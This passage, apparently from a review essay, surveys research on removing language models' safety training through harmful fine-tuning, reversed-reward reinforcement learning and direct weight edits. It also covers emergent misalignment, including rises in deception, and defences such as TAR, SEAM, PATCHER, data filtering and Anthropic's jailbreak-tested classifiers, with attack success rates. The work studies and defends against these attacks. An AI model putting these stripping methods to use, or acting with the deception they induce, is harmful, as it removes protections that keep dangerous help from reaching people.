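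In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. The resulting model behaved well on ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, about 9% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Training a damaged model on up to 10,000 good examples, as a firm might do to repair it, also left misbehaviour that the standard test missed but that appeared when a question resembled the bad data.

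Later work has both extended and weakened the finding. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open-weight Qwen models, so the effect isn't confined to OpenAI's models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varies a lot from question to question and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts where it will appear.

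Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round of bad advice made the model misaligned, 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse this, and more bad advice then seemed unable to bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. So the effect is real, at least in this model, but its speed and permanence depend partly on features of the text unrelated to morality.

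The broadest test so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 sets of narrowly bad data and measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. Because some behaviours are common even before training, they express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

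Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards scores (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time after training.

The average over all behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to the lightweight training method, which reached fewer parts of that model than of the others, rather than to robustness. Every model's answers became less coherent, though Qwen3.8-27B's barely changed. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on general ability tests, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be due to reduced ability.

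Insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average rate of 0.00 across these models on the original eight questions, but discrimination still rose by 0.18 on the researchers' scale. A careless firm could again pass the standard test with a changed model. Deception rose in every model, while help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose least, by no more than 0.176 in any model. When the researchers trained the models on the same questions with good answers, almost nothing changed.

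That last result is hard to reconcile with Qi's and Fraser's finding that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety training. It comes from newer models, different data and lighter training, and nobody has tested which of these explains the difference. I would not tell a firm that ordinary fine-tuning is safe, but the 2023 figures look like a poor guide to what it does to a current model.

### A reversed reward in reinforcement learning

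The experiments above all used supervised fine-tuning. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding three small open-weight models for detailed harmful answers and penalising them for refusing, the reverse of what their developers had done. The requests concerned cybercrime and biological or chemical hazards, and a separate model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 10.

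| Training steps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

Cao summarises this as a rise from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 steps. That is right for Llama and Ministral, but Qwen had reached only 2.5 by step 50 and took more than 100 steps to pass 7. The general pattern matches the theory's prediction for a model that still complies occasionally.

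The scores are less informative about how dangerous the answers were. Cao used the same kind of score to train the models and to measure the result, so a model could do well by learning what the scorer rewarded. One published answer about a toxic gas, from an undefended model after 185 steps, keeps repeating the words "highly" and "unstable" and contains no usable procedure. Cao presents it as an example of increasingly detailed and technical harmful content.

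Cao also proposes a defence called reward neutralization, which trains the model beforehand to refuse in as few words as possible. If every sampled answer is an equally short refusal, a hostile trainer has nothing to reinforce. The defended models scored 2.0 or less after 200 steps. But the defended model's published answer to the same question is a meaningless fragment, so it is unclear whether the model was still refusing or had broken. Cao tested the defence only against reinforcement learning, and a trainer who already has compliant answers can use supervised fine-tuning instead.

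Whether reinforcement learning weakens a model's refusals depends on what is rewarded. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that models kept their guardrails when the reward came from checkable results, such as correct sums or working code. A firm that uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's arithmetic is therefore less likely to weaken its refusals than someone who rewards it for complying with harmful requests.

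### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are of little use in judging a model that anyone can retrain. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and kept the retrained models private.

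The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up. They then tried to increase its abilities in biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. They compared it with a version of OpenAI's hosted o3 without refusals and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

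| Test | What it measures | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Below o3, level with the open models within the margin of error |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
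| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

The retrained model scored above the human expert figure of about 20% on the first test, but still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

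For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 competition challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, which required many steps in sequence, it never succeeded without hints, and neither did any other model they tested. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. More attempts would have helped, but the researchers estimated that it would need 367 per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

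OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI went on to release gpt-oss.

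This is a much better test than counting refusals, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) now recommends testing models after hostile fine-tuning before release.

Still, OpenAI was judging its own product. Its researchers say they may have fallen short of the worst case because their specialist data was limited, the tools they gave the model were simple, and they didn't restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also retrained only gpt-oss, so the comparison with other open-weight models is unfavorable to gpt-oss and doesn't show how dangerous those other models could become if retrained.

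Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison with existing models. If every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. The hacking results are from August 2025, and open-weight models are now close to the best hosted ones in hacking, so gpt-oss's score of zero is no guide to what a retrained current model could do.

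### Lost refusals and gained capability

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines, and a capability score measures how well it does when it tries. The chance of a useful answer depends on both:

P(useful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct, given that it complies)

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and 30% of its answers are correct, so it gives a useful answer to 0.6% of those requests. Removing its refusals so that it complies 98% of the time raises this to about 29% without teaching it anything. Teaching it enough to be right 40% of the time then adds about ten points. Most of the gain comes from removing refusals, but someone who looked only at the total would attribute most of it to new expertise.

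The gpt-oss results include cases of both. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, so much of the retrained model's rise above the expert figure came from knowledge the model already had. The other biology tests consist mostly of harmless questions about laboratory work, which the released model did not refuse, so higher scores on them had to come from better answers. On the hacking tests, the released model never refused, so removing refusals gained nothing, and further training gained little. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the web browser.

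A model's compliance and its general ability can also move in opposite directions. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines a hostile trainer's goal as a model that complies and keeps its general ability, so an attacker who ends up with a compliant but incoherent model has failed. Qi and colleagues saw a hint of this when more passes through harmless data didn't keep raising the harm rate, probably because the model had become worse at answering.

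A developer deciding whether to publish an open-weight model should assume that someone will remove its refusals, and ask what the model can do without them. Retraining models to add expertise brought only modest gains, even when OpenAI did it.

### Correct answers, added help and real users

Most of these experiments record whether a model complied, but a compliant answer can be useless. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asks for insults to use on a relative. One retrained model replied with a bland remark about the economy and another with a stream of abuse, and the test counted both as compliance. Errors in a laboratory procedure or in malicious code are much harder for an automatic marker to spot. OpenAI's biology tests are better because they compare answers with expert solutions, but they are still written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that accuracy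 on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory.

A retrained model's correct answer may also add little to what a search engine already offers. Testing this would require giving comparable people the same task, some with the retrained model and others with only the web, and none of these experiments did that. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models and with experts working alone. Part of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from the browser, so the tests partly measured its skill at finding information that was already online.

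No one observed real users in these experiments. Researchers chose the data, did the training and wrote the harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that outsiders have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, which shows that people outside laboratories remove refusals but not what they use the resulting models for. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists both accidental loss of safeguards and deliberate misuse as risks. It also notes that retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which favours well-funded groups.

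## Experiments with safeguards meant to survive retraining

Ten training examples can undo refusal training, and most other safeguards require a company to control users' access to the model. A safeguard built into the weights would remain even if someone ignored the licence, switched off the filters or stole the weights of a hosted model, and the developer would pay for it only once. Someone with enough money can always train a harmful model from scratch, so the safeguard only has to make the published model no better a starting point for harmful training than an untrained one.

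Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, argue for safeguards that survive retraining partly because the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked even though Meta had given them only to people it had approved. They conclude that developers should assume their weights will eventually become public and make them as harmless as possible beforehand. They also warn that if people regularly turned open models to harmful ends, regulators might restrict access, which would hurt the safety researchers who depend on such models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, add that a developer whose model anyone can easily adapt to cause serious harm may already be liable under ordinary tort law.

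### Making a harmful use expensive

People download a pretrained model because it learns new tasks from few examples. Henderson and colleagues measure that advantage like this:

gain = (best score of the pretrained model after training on n examples) − (best score of a randomly initialised model after training on the same n examples)

A self-destructing model should have a gain of zero or less on the harmful task and stay good at the tasks its developer wants. If the attacker has plenty of data, even a randomly initialized model may learn the harmful task, so the aim is then to ensure that starting from the pretrained model saves no computing time. The experiments covered only the case in which the attacker has little data.

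Their method comes from meta-learning, which trains a model with its behavior after further training in mind. In each round, the researchers simulate an attacker who adapts the model to the harmful task. They then adjust the original weights so that the attacker would have done worse, while continuing to train the model on the intended task.

One experiment tested the method of simulating an attacker during training on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The wanted task was to identify each person's profession. The blocked task was to identify their gender, as a stand-in for a government using a model to pick out members of a minority. The researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" because otherwise even a randomly initialized model learned the blocked task from ten examples. Given 50 attempts to find good training settings, the attacker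 did about as well with the blocked model as with a randomly initialized one. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating an attacker, had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 of the attacker's training steps was enough, even though the real attacker could take up to 1,000.

The researchers also faced a version of the reversed-reward problem. If a model answers every yes-or-no question wrong, anyone can get the right answers by flipping its answers. Training the model to be as wrong as possible can therefore teach it the blocked task, so the researchers added a correction to the simulated attack that catches flipped answers.

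Blocking a classifier from learning one harmful task is far from making a chat model safe, because the developer has to name each harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. This is manageable for one task but much harder for everything a chat model might do.

### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues brought the idea to modern language models with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first add an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to survive retraining. Then they run 750 rounds of a second kind of training for dangerous knowledge, or 100 for refusals:

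1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy is.
3. Work out which change to the weights would make that copy safer, and apply it to the original. This is a shortcut, because tracing the effect of the original weights through the whole attack would take too much computation.
4. In the same update, keep the original close to its earlier behaviour on ordinary text.

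In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR penalises the harm that remains possible, and E is the average over different attacks. L_retain penalises damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λs weight the two penalties.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When the researchers maximised the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error explode in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Maximising the attacked model's uncertainty about the next word worked better and eventually held the attacker back at every simulated step.

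They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless, but someone who can answer them probably knows related dangerous material. Guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

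| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU's protection mostly vanished while TAR's mostly held, but TAR lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Few companies would publish a model with such a large drop.

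TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama model answered 72.5% of harmful requests and the TAR version answered 63.9%. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, and it was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning it had not been trained against. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune the model on a modest budget and excluded attacks through prompts.

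### SEAM: a model that breaks when someone retrains it

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method meant to leave a model useless if an attacker trains it on harmful tasks. The gradient of a model's error is the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM is designed to make the gradients for harmful and useful tasks point in opposite directions, so that training the model on harmful tasks makes it worse at useful ones.

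If an attacker takes a small step of size η to get better at harmful tasks, the error on useful tasks changes by about −η · (g_a · g_b), where g_a is the gradient for harmful tasks and g_b is the gradient for useful ones. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the error on useful tasks goes up.

The full objective has three parts:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

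The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed, so minimising it pushes them towards opposition and sets the trap. L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse, which also kept its ordinary abilities stable. The coefficients α and β set the balance among these terms.

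Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B at five strengths and repeated each attack 20 times. In the table, harm is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Attack | Ordinary model: harm | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
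| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Under attack, the ordinary model became harmful but stayed capable. The SEAM model stayed safe under weak attacks and lost its abilities under strong ones. Before any attack, SEAM had lowered the model's ability score by less than one point, and the model still learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. In one test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, a mix that resembles a careless firm's data more than an adversary's. The ordinary model's harm score rose to 76.6, while the SEAM model's rose to only 9.5 and its abilities stayed intact.

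An attacker who breaks the model loses little, though, because they still have the original file and can start again. SEAM deters them only if every method of harmful retraining breaks the model. Wang and colleagues tried several ways to avoid this and none worked, but they have not ruled out an attack designed to teach the model one harmful skill while protecting its other abilities. They also haven't tested SEAM on very large models.

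### Attacks that involve no training

Both methods are based on the assumption that an attacker has to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead tried to reach the knowledge already in the model by bypassing its refusals. They used two well-known techniques that take little compute: editing the weights directly and manipulating the text the model works from. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three standard sets of harmful requests.

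| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Weight edit | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Refusal training only | 13% | 85% | 86% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 73% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Refusal training only | 5% | 97% | 99% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 96% | 88% |
| | TAR | 4% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Refusal training only | 7% | 97% | 98% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 93% | 87% |
| | TAR | 29% | 33% | 38% |

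Kuo and colleagues report that, across all the models they tested, the share of requests answered rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. This summary is slightly inaccurate, because TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. They also counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked, which overstates what a single attempt would achieve. But ten variants chosen in advance still achieved about 85% of the full rate on average.

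SEAM barely helped against the weight edit. TAR seems to have done better, but the paper's figures for it vary. With the same number of variants, the edit's success rate on HarmBench is 33% in one table and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, the rate is 83% in a separate experiment instead of 26%. The TAR model scored only 47.4% on a general knowledge test, against 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for SEAM, so some of its apparent safety may come from lost ability.

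Kuo and colleagues also ran ordinary fine-tuning attacks, and the results count against SEAM more than the weight edit does. The attack success rate was 73.4% with SEAM and 76.6% without it, although Wang and colleagues had reported that SEAM also worked on Llama-3.1-8B. Kuo and colleagues built their version with different training data, which may explain the conflicting results. If so, SEAM's protection depends heavily on training data that the developer has to choose without knowing what the attacker will do.

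ART, proposed as a partial repair, applies TAR's idea to the weight edit. In each round, it simulates the edit, finds the layer where the edit does the most harm, and trains the original weights so that the edited model stays bad at harmful answers. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, ART cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49% with refusal training alone, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAR and ART together cut the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6% to 43% and that of the edit from 99% to 67%.

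ART can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, though the effect depends on what it is combined with. In the test, the ordinary Gemma model refused none, and the version with ART refused 11%. Adding ART to SEAM raised the rate from 3% to 9%, but adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5%.

### Simulating longer attacks

TAR practises against attacks of 64 steps, while a real attacker might take thousands. Simulating a long attack in every round would be very expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gets around this with a method called PATCHER, which simulates one long attack and reuses it. PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records how far each weight has moved. This displacement, δ, then stands in for the attack during the next 1,000 steps of safety training, which minimise

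α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the model's error on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term keeps the attacked model safe, and the second keeps the original model safe. α is 0.5, so the two terms count equally. The cycle runs 15 times.

A proof in the paper supports simulating longer attacks. It gives an upper limit on the error in the defender's training signal, and that limit shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. Reusing δ for a while adds little to the limit. But the proof assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data, which a real developer won't have.

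The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. After a fine-tuning attack with data similar to that used in PATCHER's training, attack success rates on three sets of requests were 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5%, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% for plain safety training. The paper's abstract reports these as reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% relative to the plain model's rates. With the attack data least like its training data, PATCHER lowered the success rate on the first set only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples, and simulating attacks much longer than 300 steps helped little more.

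PATCHER took about two and a quarter times as long as plain safety training, or about one and a half times with extra chips. It also made the model harder to manipulate through prompts, which TAR didn't attempt. But PATCHER's main experiments don't include the weight edit that defeated SEAM.

In the same comparison, TAR did worse than plain safety training, with attack success rates between 80% and 94% when the attack data was familiar. TAR's developers had found a modest benefit for refusals, and Kuo and colleagues had found a larger one. The three groups used different models and attacks, and researchers don't always tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. A developer couldn't predict from these results how well TAR would protect a new model.

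### Defences inside a fine-tuning service

A company that trains its own hosted model for a customer can apply safeguards before, during or after that training. TAR, SEAM and PATCHER act before training, so a developer can also use them on open-weight models. Safeguards that act during or after training require the company to run the training.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, act during training. Language models contain hundreds of attention heads, components that decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Many heads put much of their attention on a single word, often the first, whatever it means. The researchers measured how strongly each head does this on harmful answers and subtracted the figure for refusals. As they put more harmful data into training, more heads had a positive difference. Surgery therefore adds a penalty for positive differences:

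training error on the customer's data + λ · average over all heads of max(0, difference)

The causal explanation is less certain than the scores. Liu and colleagues tested it by switching heads off, but they describe the result in opposite ways in different parts of the paper.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, act both before and during training. Beforehand, they shape the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients and so teach it little. During training, they compare how likely the model considers the customer's answer with how likely it considers a standard refusal:

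r = log(probability of the customer's answer / probability of a refusal)

Each example then counts in proportion to exp(r/τ), where τ controls how strongly the method favours examples with higher r. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch consists of a maths problem with r = 3 and a harmful request with r = −1. The exponentials are 20.1 and 0.37, so the maths problem gets 98% of the influence on the update and the harmful request gets 2%. The screening relies on the model's existing safety training, so nobody has to label the customer's data.

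The table shows the share of harmful answers and the accuracy on the customer's task after training on mixed data. The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models, and a fifth of the examples were harmful in the Antibody tests but only a tenth in the Surgery tests.

| Method and model | Customer's task | Harmful answers, without and with the defence | Task accuracy, without and with the defence |
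|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B | Judging sentiment | 36.3% → 1.5% | 92.7% → 93.6% |
| | Sorting news | 34.6% → 1.2% | 85.4% → 87.3% |
| | Maths | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| | General instructions | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |
| Surgery, Llama-3-8B | Judging sentiment | 34.2% → 9.4% | 94.5% → 94.5% |
| | Sorting news | 31.0% → 7.4% | 90.3% → 88.6% |
| | Maths | 27.6% → 8.9% | 64.7% → 68.5% |

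These results are much better than those for open-weight models, with little downside for customers. Antibody is weakest on general instructions, where an older defence called Lisa did better, with 11.4% harmful answers. One likely reason is that harmful requests look more like general instructions than like maths problems. Surgery stops working when training changes the weights too fast. In that test, harmful answers rose to 23.3% and maths accuracy fell to 6.2%, but a company that runs the training can avoid such settings.

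Surgery also helps firms that weaken a model's safeguards by accident. When the maths data contained nothing harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 15.1% of test requests after ordinary training and 5.5% with Surgery. Deliberate attackers are harder to stop. Antibody gives an example little weight only if the model is more likely to refuse the request than to give the example's answer, so examples written to look innocent, like those that got past every screening tool Qi and colleagues tried, might still have their full effect.

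Defences that act after training try to repair the model, for example by removing the weights most responsible for harm or by merging it with the original. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that this is hard when the company doesn't know which examples did the damage or how they changed the model. They combined two defences that act before training, Vaccine and Booster. The combination produced the least harmful text, but Booster alone preserved more refusals, keeping half of them after an attack. They used only ten prompts and one run for each setting, so this is only weak evidence that a model's willingness to refuse and the harm in its answers need to be measured separately.

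### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering acts much earlier, before the model has learned anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological weapons. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

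The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of specialist terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This step clears more than 90% of documents with very little computation. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then identifies which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

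The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document the list catches, about 8% of the main training data. Another version uses the second stage in the final phase of training, when models see more specialised text, which cuts the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The researchers deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities, though someone doing legitimate work in virology would presumably miss some of the removed text.

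The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on, so a well-funded attacker could train them on much more.

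The tests also confirmed that, as Casper and colleagues describe, a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helps prevent this. But no defence or combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it such text.

The models were small, had no chat training, and scored only about 50% on the biology test even without filtering. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related science that the filter left in.

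### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. The TAR experiments fit this description. RMU lowered the biosecurity score by 39 points, and fine-tuning brought back 34 of them. Some of that recovery could be new learning, since the attackers trained on relevant text. But filtered models learned much less from far more text, which suggests that RMU had never removed most of the ability that returned.

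Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model, so the developer has to block every route to it, including routes nobody has thought of yet, while an attacker needs only one. TAR and SEAM concentrated on fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues reached the knowledge by editing the weights instead. They conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will probably require removing the knowledge itself.

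An attacker using a filtered model has to supply the missing information. Reinforcement learning is little help, since it can only strengthen answers the model already produces. Fine-tuning requires a large collection of relevant text, and prompting requires the right document. Filtering should therefore hinder a novice much more than a trained biologist with access to the literature. It does little against manipulation or fraud, and censors can also use it.

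The tests of filtering didn't measure how much the model adds by explaining dangerous text, which is what matters because an attacker who can get past a filter already has the text.

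## What companies' controls on hosted models have achieved

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can read what customers ask, stop an answer halfway through, close accounts, change a filter overnight or switch the model off for everyone, so it doesn't have to rely on safeguards trained into the weights. This is the strongest argument for platform safeguards, and a good one, but most of the published evidence for it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models they test.

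### Checks on customers who retrain a hosted model

A fine-tuning service can verify a customer's identity, which makes it harder for someone with a closed account to return under another name. It can also filter the uploaded examples and test the finished model before letting the customer use it. Qi and colleagues, among others, have found that screening individual examples is not enough, so the final test matters a lot.

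According to OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, the company screens a model for safety even when a customer only pauses training to try a half-trained version. The guide doesn't give figures on how many models fail, so it is hard to judge how strict the screening is. A data filter also has less to check in reinforcement fine-tuning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the customer's file doesn't contain the answers the model will learn from. The company therefore has to judge what the grader rewards as well.

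Testing the finished model can also miss bad behavior. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues retrained did well on a standard test but misbehaved on questions that resembled their bad training data. The company can still monitor how people use a fine-tuned model and put filters around it, so someone who trains the refusals out of a hosted model would have to get each answer past them.

OpenAI began closing its own fine-tuning service in May 2026 and will accept no new training after January 6, 2027. It scheduled customers' tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down earlier, on October 23, 2026, along with o4-mini, the only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning.

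OpenAI's notice gives no reason, safety or otherwise, for the closure. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer guessed that it might be meant to save money. The closure removes one way of retraining a hosted model, but it doesn't apply to the other five companies that Stanford HAI listed in 2024, and customers can switch to an open-weight model and train it themselves.

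### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic has published detailed test results for its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The filters are classifiers, smaller models that judge whether a text is harmful. As in Constitutional AI, the researchers start with a written "constitution", which here lists what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example conversations based on the list, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off at any point. To cover a new danger, the company rewrites the list and retrains the classifiers.

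The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only once or twice would be of limited use.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a low estimate of just over 3,000. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the setup let through some text that the classifier had already flagged.

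The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on attacks related to chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of ordinary customers' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. People spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, whereas the tolerable refusal rate and computing costs are those of the later version.

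*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also needs little enough compute to be practical. The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, starts with a linear probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute and runs as the model writes. The probe sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this system, and the table compares it with three earlier designs. A serious bypass is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

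| Design | Serious bypasses found | Share of ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system: probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

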